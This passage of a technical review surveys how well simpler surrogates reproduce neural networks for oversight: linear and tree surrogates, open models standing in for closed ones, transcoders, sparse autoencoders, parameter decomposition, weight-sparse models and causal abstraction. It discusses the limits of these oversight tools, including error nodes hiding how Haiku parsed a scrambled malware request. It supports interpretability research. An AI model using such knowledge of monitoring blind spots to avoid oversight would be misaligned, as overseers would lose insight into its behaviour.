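The simplest case is a single ReLU unit, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input has mean 0 and variance 1, the best line is 0.5x + 0.40 and the best quadratic is 0.20x² + 0.5x + 0.20. The table gives the error at each degree, along with the number of coefficients for a whole layer with 896 inputs and outputs, the width of Nguyen's small story model:

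| Degree | Variance unexplained, one ReLU unit | Coefficients, layer of width 896 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 0.8 million |
| 2 | 3.3% | 719 million |
| 3 | 3.3% | 645 billion |
| 4 | 1.4% | 577 trillion |

Degree 3 doesn't help because ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and |x|/2 is symmetric around zero. The quadratic is already a very good fit, but for one layer it needs over four times as many coefficients as Nguyen's entire network has parameters, or over twice as many if each pair is stored only once. Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the practical limit. The quadratic also fits well only on the assumed inputs. For example, at x = −5 the unit outputs 0, but the quadratic gives about 2.7.

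Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a network with one hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits. A quadratic function explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Even for this network, the exact solution took too much computation for realistic inputs, so they started from a simplified solution and finished the fit by ordinary training.

Belrose and Rigg then used the linear surrogate to predict how the network would fail. The surrogate's coefficients depend on only ten directions in the space of 784 pixel values. When they removed four of these directions from the test images, the network's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits. This is much better evidence than a high score on ordinary images, because the surrogate correctly predicted the effect of a change the network had not been trained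 on.

### High fidelity without the network's advantage

Surrogates can match a network well and still lack what makes it better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures this with a linearity score, λ(f), the share of the variance in a network's outputs that the best linear surrogate explains. (This λ has nothing to do with the price of complexity.)

Eshbaugh trained three models on data about medical insurance costs: a linear model fitted to the actual costs, a small neural network, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions. The surrogate's linearity score was 0.92. The network explained 87% of the variance in actual costs, the ordinary linear model 78%, and the surrogate only 67%.

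This result is partly unavoidable, because least squares already finds the linear model with the smallest error on the same data, so a linear surrogate can at best match it. Craven and Shavlik's trees could beat C4.5 because C4.5 doesn't find the best possible tree.

The gap is oddly large, though. If all the fits and scores used the same data, the surrogate's squared error would equal the ordinary linear model's error plus the linear part of the network's own error. The surrogate's error is 33% of the variance and the linear model's is 22%, so the linear part would be 11%, out of a total network error of 13%. A linear correction would then raise the variance the network explains from 87% to 98%, which seems implausibly high for insurance costs. Differences between training and test data, or an imperfect fit, may explain some of the gap.

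An overseer wants a surrogate to copy the network's mistakes, so a surrogate's low accuracy on the task isn't a defect in itself. In the more relevant experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested them on the richest and poorest tenths as well. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in the middle and among the richest, but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, so stable fidelity was not evidence that the network was still accurate. Among the poorest, the network's error hardly changed, at 0.55, but the linearity score dropped to 0.29.

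### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

An overseer could study an existing open model instead of training a surrogate, and hope that the closed model works the same way. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues tested this in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. For each question, they recorded a model's log-odds, the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed.

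This gives two measures of agreement between a pair of models. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation (r²) of their log-odds, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation of the changes after deletions. The median over all pairs was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Attribution fidelity was only 0.17 when single words were deleted instead of sentences. The earlier conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* concluded that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" how similarly models behave.

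The full paper qualifies this considerably. Two models that usually get the answer right will both have high log-odds on the "true" questions and low log-odds on the "false" ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Deletion effects are differences within one question, so this shared offset cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each correct answer:

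| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap between prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity nearly disappears within one answer and reverses when both models are right, so it doesn't show that models generally agree on answers more than on reasons. But an attribution fidelity of 0.45 is still low. Repeated runs of the same models would allow at least 0.91, so random variation explains almost none of the disagreement. Prediction fidelity is still a good way to choose a stand-in, because pairs with higher prediction fidelity also tended to have higher attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94).

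Open models had similar patterns of attention across sentences, with a median r² of 0.90, but one model's attention was a poor predictor of another's deletion effects. It explained only 0.2% of the variation in those effects, and about 20% of the variation in their size, ignoring direction.

A stand-in model can be much more reliable on some questions than it is on average. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the other questions, it did so 47% of the time. An overseer can identify the first group of questions from Qwen alone, though Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify them.

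Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. Explaining 50 GPT-4o answers with LIME takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100, so they had smaller models generate the explanations. These reached over 90% of the fidelity of explanations from the expensive model, at about a tenth of the cost. However, their method rejects any small model that doesn't reach 90% on a sample, then uses the rest only on inputs where both models give the same answer. These two filters largely guarantee the 90% figure, so the paper mainly shows that enough small models pass to save money.

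None of these stand-ins was trained to imitate its target, and a distilled model might do better. The check also needs log-probabilities, which users can't get from the Claude and GPT-5 models, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave those models out.

### What agreement on outputs can tell an overseer

A test on fresh inputs estimates average agreement on inputs of the same kind. Farooq and Iqbal checked 20,000 decisions, enough to measure a disagreement rate of 2.1% quite precisely. The effect on safety depends on where the disagreements occur. Over a 200-step flight, a drone and its tree would differ about four times, and in the worst case any of these differences could cause a crash. In simulations, the predicted collision rate was 0.3% for the trees and the measured rate was 0.2% for the networks. These rates were close partly because only 7% of the disagreements occurred near another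 drone. The chance of reaching all three targets differed more, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks.

Agreement between the surrogate and the network is very weak evidence about rare behaviour. A random sample of 100,000 labelled inputs will probably miss a one-in-a-million failure, and even if it included one case, a small tree would probably treat it as noise. The absence of a rare behaviour from the surrogate is therefore no evidence that the network lacks it.

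A surrogate whose outputs match the network's may still respond differently to changes in the input. Suppose a network computes g(x) + 0.01 · sin(1000x) and the surrogate computes g(x). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by as much as 10. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that explanations drawn from a surrogate can be arbitrarily far from those of the original model. Correlated inputs cause a similar problem. If two warning signs always appear together in the test data, the network may use one and the surrogate the other, and only a test where one appears without the other will reveal this.

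An overseer can still use a surrogate to decide what to test. Searching a tree for every path that ends in a dangerous action takes very little compute, and running the target network on inputs from those paths takes only a little more. If the network also outputs the dangerous action, the overseer has found a real failure. If it doesn't, the overseer has found an error in the tree, and the network may still fail on inputs for which the tree outputs a safe action.

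## Can the parts of a network be replaced by simpler ones?

A distilled tree reproduces a network's answers but uses nothing from inside the network. Researchers can instead replace some of the network's parts with simpler ones and leave the rest unchanged. They mostly do this with the MLPs, which are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

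### Autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders, like the one for GPT-4 described earlier, are an attempt to undo this. They rebuild the activations x at one point in the network in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The first step computes one number for each latent, and the function σ sets all but a few of them to zero. The second step adds up one fixed direction for each latent still active. There are usually far more latents than activations, so each latent can specialise in something narrow. Training lowers the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and limits the number of active latents, either by penalising them or by keeping only the k largest.

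An autoencoder describes the values at one point, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder uses the same two equations, except that x is the input to an MLP and the target is the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP. Its latents are usually called features. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders to study how Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote "an", and setting such features to zero made "an" less likely.

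Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but adds to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a₁ to aₗ are the feature activations in the layers so far, the imitation of the MLP in layer l is

ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ · a₁ + W₂→ₗ · a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ · aₗ

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a replacement with 30 million features and 235 active per token had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, nearly twice the error for the 18-layer model.

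### An exact copy for one prompt

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a write-up by an interpretability company, distinguishes two kinds of replacement model. A full replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstruction in place of every MLP output. A local replacement model corrects each reconstruction by its error, which gives back the original outputs. To build one, researchers:

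1. Run the target network on one prompt and record the output y of every MLP.
2. Compute the transcoder's reconstruction ŷ on the same activations, and store the error e = y − ŷ for every layer and token.
3. Build a model that outputs ŷ + e in place of each MLP, with the stored e as a constant.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their recorded values.

On this prompt, the result matches the target network exactly. Freezing also makes the interactions linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Hanna and Ameisen note that the direct effects calculated this way are exact only given the frozen values.

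Even an empty transcoder would match the MLP exactly, because the error term would then be the MLP's whole output. The correction is also guaranteed to be exact only on the input it was computed from. Suppose an MLP takes a single number x and computes x², while its transcoder computes 2x. On a prompt where x is 3, the outputs are 9 and 6, so the stored error is 3. The corrected version, 2x + 3, is exact at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 11 instead of 16.

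Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same intervention in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch then grew considerably from layer to layer, with worse errors in the size of the effects than in their direction. Larger dictionaries (sets of features) did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. The graphs are still useful for guessing what matters, since the calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first.

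An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so anyone tracing a computation backwards has to stop there. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but not how the model worked out what the text meant. An overseer would particularly want to understand this kind of prompt, but such text is rare in training data, so the transcoder was probably poor at reconstructing it.

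Freezing the attention patterns also hides part of the model's computation. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traced the answer to a feature active at option B. It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step went through attention. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this limit by defining "no detectable signal" from a group of features as no detectable effect within the MLP pathway, with attention held fixed.

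Cross-layer transcoders can also make a computation that takes several steps look shorter than it is. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read but may misrepresent how the network works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this problem in a small logical network whose true steps were known. The transcoders reproduced the network's behaviour but rewrote chains of several steps as sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. A feature that writes directly to a later layer avoids the penalty for activating another feature there.

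### Dictionary size and active features

An overseer can set the level of an autoencoder with two numbers, the size of the dictionary n and the number of active latents k. In the GPT-4 experiments, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance that a fully trained autoencoder leaves unexplained:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

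The second part doesn't depend on n, so it is a floor that no larger dictionary removes. Putting some values into the formula gives:

| Latents in the dictionary | 8 active | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 58% | 47% | 39% |
| 1 million | 47% | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 41% | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 22% | 20% | 18% |

For a dictionary of a million latents with 32 active, quadrupling the number of active latents (28%) helps more than making the dictionary 16 times as large (30%). But extra active latents take more effort to read, while a larger dictionary mostly takes more compute. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Compute per token grows in proportion to n, so fully training a dictionary 16 times as large takes about 100 times the compute.

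The last row is an extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally. In principle, an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible input its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, so Gao and colleagues don't treat low error with few active latents as a goal in itself.

Real autoencoders move in this direction as they grow. Training tends to split a general latent for punctuation marks into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse version called absorption. In a 300-latent autoencoder for a model trained on children's stories, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent autoencoder for the same model, the corresponding latent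 no longer responded to "Lily", because a new latent responded to that name instead. An overseer who moved up a level to get more detail would find that a latent that used to work now missed some cases.

Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had narrower features.

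### Small dictionaries inside large ones

Bussmann and colleagues' solution is to train all the sizes at once, like Russian dolls. A Matryoshka autoencoder has a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, and the first m latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own for every size m in the series:

loss = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all latents)‖²

If the latent for female words is in the smallest dictionary, it has to fire on "Lily" even when a larger dictionary has a specific latent for that name, because the smallest dictionary would otherwise fail to reconstruct "Lily". The latents in the smallest dictionary therefore stay general, and the ones added in larger dictionaries supply detail.

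Bussmann and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known general and specific features. The standard autoencoder switched off the general latent whenever a specific one was active, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true structure. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, Matryoshka autoencoders had far less absorption and a slightly higher reconstruction error.

Most methods need a separate training run for each level, but this one produces all the levels in a single run. In the version for Gemma, a latent counts as active after training if it exceeds a fixed threshold, regardless of the other latents, so someone who wants only the first 1,000 can skip computing the rest. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the training doesn't guarantee that the levels will contain the same features in another run,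 or with a different number of active latents.

### Splitting the weights

A transcoder is a different kind of function from the MLP it replaces, so its features don't correspond to particular weights in the network. Bushnaq and colleagues split up the weights themselves with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

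W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it measures the input along one direction V and writes the result along one direction U. A 768 by 3,072 matrix contains 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one piece needs only 3,840. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for concepts in superposition.

The delta component Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and Δ add up exactly to the original weights. It has the same role as the error terms in a local replacement model, but it is one fixed matrix for all inputs, while the error terms are recomputed for each prompt.

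A separate small network then predicts a causal importance g for every piece at every position in the text. If g is 1, the piece has to stay. If g is 0, one should be able to remove it completely or partly without changing the output. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each piece by a mask m, which can take any value between g and 1:

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ

The delta component always has an importance of 0, so its mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The output with W′ should match the original output for every permitted set of masks. There are far too many sets to try them all, so training uses random masks and adversarial ones, which are optimized to make the two outputs differ as much as possible.

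Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to some value and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both could count as unimportant under the weaker test. Under the stricter test both count as important, because a mask of 1 on the first and 0 on the second leaves the value off by 5. The stricter test also discourages splitting one mechanism into many pieces. If training divided a mechanism into fifty specialised copies and marked only one as important at a time, random masks would turn the other 49 partly on and ruin the output.

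The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output, with the most damaging masks found |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output, with random masks |
| Importance minimality | Total importance, the sum of gᵖ over all pieces and positions |
| Frequency minimality | The same sum, with each piece weighted by log₂(1 + its total use in the batch) |
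| Delta size | The squared size of the delta components |

The fourth term is there because a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs. Suppose a piece is fully important at 1,000 positions in a batch, 500 for each job. Its frequency penalty is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Two separate pieces with 500 positions each would have a total penalty of 1,000 × log₂(501), or about 8,970. The importance term is 1,000 either way, so only the frequency term is lower when the jobs are separated.

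### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their four-layer language model, which has 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, and an average of 205 of those (2.1%) had an importance above zero at any one position. Those 205 pieces contain at most 0.8 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the network outside its vocabulary tables. This gives a reader less to examine, but it doesn't reduce the computation, because an extra network is needed to find which pieces matter at each position.

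The shares of pretraining compute recovered that appeared earlier come from switching on different pieces, always without the delta component:

| Pieces switched on | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|
| All pieces | 82% |
| Important pieces, and random amounts of the others | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 11% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 8% |

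The first three rows would be the same if the unimportant pieces made no difference, so the drop from 82% to 12% means that these pieces have a considerable effect together, even if each does little by itself. Still, 12% for all the layers at once compares well with 10% for the GPT-4 autoencoder, which replaced the values at only one layer. This comparison is very rough because the two networks are so different.

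The adversarial results are weaker. The KL divergence rises from 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks to 40 nats after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160. Training included such masks, so this lack of robustness is a failure by the method's own standard.

When the number of available pieces increased eightfold, from half the original number to four times it, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (The count here is lower because it includes only pieces active at least once in a million tokens.) In transcoders, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. A stable count is good evidence against splitting, but it also means an overseer can't get a finer level of approximation by adding pieces. The only simple adjustment is the importance threshold,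 which lowers the result in the table above from 12% to just 8%.

Parameter decomposition also covers attention, which transcoders do not. Each attention layer has several heads, which determine where in the text the model draws information from. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one pair of pieces made several heads in the same layer attend to the most recent tokens. Removing one piece of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other piece of the same matrix had little effect. Researchers usually study heads one by one, which could easily miss a mechanism that several heads share.

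When each replaced all four MLPs, the decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same level of sparsity. But the decomposition had been trained to match the final output, while the transcoders had been trained only to match each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear advantage, although the transcoders still did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained on.

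### Pruned neurons compared with transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked whether transcoders are needed. Their alternative uses the network's own neurons. For each token, it keeps the 50 or so most active neurons in an MLP and sets the rest to zero, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. They then train one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output.

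Ameisen and colleagues found thresholded neurons clearly worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result for uncorrected neurons in Gemma 3 4B, which had a high KL divergence and left more than 100% of the variance unexplained. With the linear map, the corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but still left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did. The same pattern appeared in other models. The map has only 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,000 features.

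So the transcoders had the lower reconstruction error and the neurons the lower replacement error. This can happen because reconstruction error counts all directions equally, but later layers don't use them equally. If δ is the error in one layer's output, the reconstruction error is the squared length δᵀδ. For a small δ, the KL divergence of the network's output is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀHδ

where the matrix H describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change in each direction. Suppose 99% of the variance in an MLP's output lies in direction A, which later layers ignore, and 1% lies in direction B, which decides between "yes" and "no". A surrogate that copies A and omits B leaves 1% unexplained but loses the decision. A surrogate that copies B and only half the variance in A leaves 49.5% unexplained, yet the network's output doesn't change at all.

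Shabalin and Piotrowski's further tests fit this explanation. Adding more terms to the correction, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence. The extra accuracy was apparently in directions that hardly affect the output.

But the comparison is somewhat unfair to transcoders, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to lower the KL divergence and don't report giving the transcoders a similar correction. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from this training, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' first comparison.

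A second finding, which doesn't depend on the correction, is that many transcoder features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In a late layer of Gemma 3 27B, such features made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of all feature activations. In the 4-billion-parameter version, they made up 9% of the dictionary and 64% of activations. Early layers had few of them.

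The remaining features look much less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a transcoder's slopes (how each output changes with each input) with those of the real MLP. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron copies alone, and 0.05 for all the other features together. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With a million features each, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. Many of the other features had hardly moved from their random starting directions. Similarly, Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random start but which scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

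Growing a dictionary from 32,000 to a million features increased the number of reproducible features from about 10,000 to only 22,000, so most of what a very large dictionary adds may be an accident of training. But transcoders find some things that neurons don't. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The transcoder feature was responding to the right phrase 76% of the time, and the neuron almost never was. Attribution graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than those built from one family of transcoders, though not the other. An overseer might prefer corrected neurons for a faithful stand-in and a transcoder for finding a narrow concept.

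### Networks with very few connections

OpenAI researchers have tried to avoid the problem by training networks that are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections.

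They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to about an 86% probability for the right answer. They froze all other units at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another records which kind, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

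A circuit for nested lists gave a better test of understanding. The model seemed to judge how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that very long lists, which they hadn't studied, would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake as well as the pruned one, and so did dense models of similar ability.

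*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and don't expect them ever to reach the frontier.

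### Bridges to a dense model

A weight-sparse network is not a surrogate of anything, because it is a separate network that may solve the same task in another way. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to tie one to an existing dense model. Before every attention layer and every MLP, they added a bridge, which is a pair of simple maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together on three things:

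- The sparse model has to predict text well by itself.
- Each bridge has to translate accurately in both directions.
- Mixed runs, which start in one model and cross over to the other at some layer, have to give nearly the same output as the dense model.

The third requirement is the most important because it makes it harder for the sparse model to reach the right answer by unrelated steps. The dense model has to be able to use the sparse model's intermediate results. The training covers only runs that cross between the two models once, although a network with L layers has 2ᴸ possible mixtures of dense and sparse layers.

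The results so far cover two tasks in a four-layer dense model. In the first, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. In the second, they made a line of code that began with "return" look as if it began with "while", and the dense model became more likely to end it with a colon, though the effect was weaker. This is early evidence that the two models share some intermediate steps, but it doesn't show that the sparse circuit accounts for everything the dense model does on these tasks.

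Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead narrow the task by approximating only what fine-tuning changed. They took a language model and a version of it fine-tuned to reason at length, kept the original model's MLPs, and added a small transcoder beside each one to supply the difference. They also used the bridging loss.

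This took far fewer features than ordinary transcoders, which typically need 20 to 200 active features. With an average of 0.1 active features per layer and token, the combined model agreed with the reasoning model's top prediction 86.4% of the time. With 10 active features, it agreed 90.8% of the time, and without any transcoders, 71.5%. Hu and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the layers. The KL divergence was always lower than when they replaced all of them, so the later layers were probably not just cancelling the errors of earlier ones.

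About 2.5% of the features were responsible for hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features from the combined model cut the length of its answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The surrogate keeps the original MLPs unchanged, so an overseer learns what the fine-tuning changed but nothing about behaviour the original model already had.

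## When is a coarse description a true abstraction of the network?

A surrogate can reproduce a network's outputs and still get the intermediate steps wrong, as cross-layer transcoders do when they turn a chain of steps into a sum of single steps. Causal abstraction is a theory of when the steps are right. Roughly, a surrogate is an abstraction of the target network if changing a value inside the surrogate always has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network.

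### Two maps and a swap

The theory treats both models as causal models, meaning a set of variables and a rule for calculating each variable from others. The network's variables are its activations. The surrogate, which this literature calls the high-level model, has far fewer variables, and a person can usually say what they stand for. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, connects the two models with a pair of maps:

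- The state map τ translates the network's internal state into values of the high-level variables.
- The intervention map ω translates an intervention on the high-level model into an intervention in the network.

The high-level model H is an exact abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i on H,

τ(state of N on x, under ω(i)) = state of H on x, under i

(Some papers define ω in the opposite direction, from the network to the high-level model, but the idea is the same.)

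A network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) is small enough to check by hand. It receives two pairs of numbers, each 0 or 1, and decides whether the pairs are of the same kind, meaning that both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal ones. The first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

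If a pair is equal, both of its units are 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. With a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, the rest of the network computes

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The result is 0 for "same kind" and 0.01 for "different". The high-level model has three variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal, B₂ is 1 if the second pair is equal, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match. The state map sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 when y = 0.

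An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but gives an internal variable the value it has on another input, the source. In this example, the base is (0, 0, 1, 1), the source is (1, 0, 0, 1), and the swapped variable is B₁, so the intervention on the network copies h₁ and h₂ from the source run.

| Run | High-level model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Base | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, C = 1 | h = (0, 0, 0, 0), y = 0 |
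| Source | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 | h = (1, 0, 0, 1), y = 0 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, C = 0 | h = (1, 0, 0, 0), y = 0.01 |

Both inputs give "same kind" by themselves, but the mixture gives "different" in both models. Suppose someone thought that h₁ alone stored B₁. With (0, 1, 0, 1) as the source, h₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying it leaves the network's output at "same kind", while the high-level model's output changes to "different". Comparing the two models' outputs on all 16 inputs would not have revealed this mistake.

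The abstraction also depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. If the pairs are (1, 0) and (0.001, 0), both are unequal, so the high-level model outputs "same kind". But the network outputs 0.008, which means "different". The network makes this error whenever the difference within one pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other.

### When only some swaps succeed

Large networks rarely store a variable in a few dedicated units, so researchers often use distributed alignment search. This method trains a set of directions in activation space so that swapping the values along them has, as often as possible, the same effect on the output as swapping the variable in the coarse description. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the coarse description give the same output.

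Training the map risks finding structure that isn't there. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that if we don't assume networks store values linearly, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network. High accuracy is therefore meaningful only if the maps are simple.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could add any three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10. They then tested several high-level models of each layer, which differed in the quantity the layer was supposed to hold. In the first four layers, they could swap X, Y or Z separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, X + Y was the most accurate of the partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text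 from left to right and can combine X and Y before it reaches Z. But none of the partial sums was fully accurate, and a model that passes 70% of swaps could be nearly right or quite misleading.

Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so they assign a different high-level model to each group of inputs:

1. For each candidate model, test swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 inputs, in both directions. This takes 999,000 swaps per candidate.
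2. Use a greedy search to find a large set of inputs among which a candidate reaches the required accuracy.
3. Assign the largest such set to its candidate, remove those inputs and repeat.
4. Give the remaining inputs to a trivial model, in which the layer simply holds the total. This model is always accurate and explains nothing about the steps.

The share of inputs with a non-trivial model measures how much the combination explains. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", single models explained at most half of the inputs when every swap had to succeed. One combination of two models explained 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, single models explained all the inputs too. The pattern was similar on the arithmetic task, where combinations explained more inputs than single models at accuracies of 90% and above.

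This lets an overseer choose between explaining more inputs and explaining them more accurately. However, accuracy is measured only on swaps between inputs in the same group. The groups are also lists of inputs that passed, with no rule for placing a new one, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to list. As with Nguyen's n-gram rules, a model chosen after testing describes the network's behaviour but can't predict it.

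### Connecting one level to the next

A graded approximation needs several abstractions in a row. Suppose H is an abstraction of the network N, and a coarser model S is an abstraction of H with maps τ′ and ω′. Then one can compose the maps:

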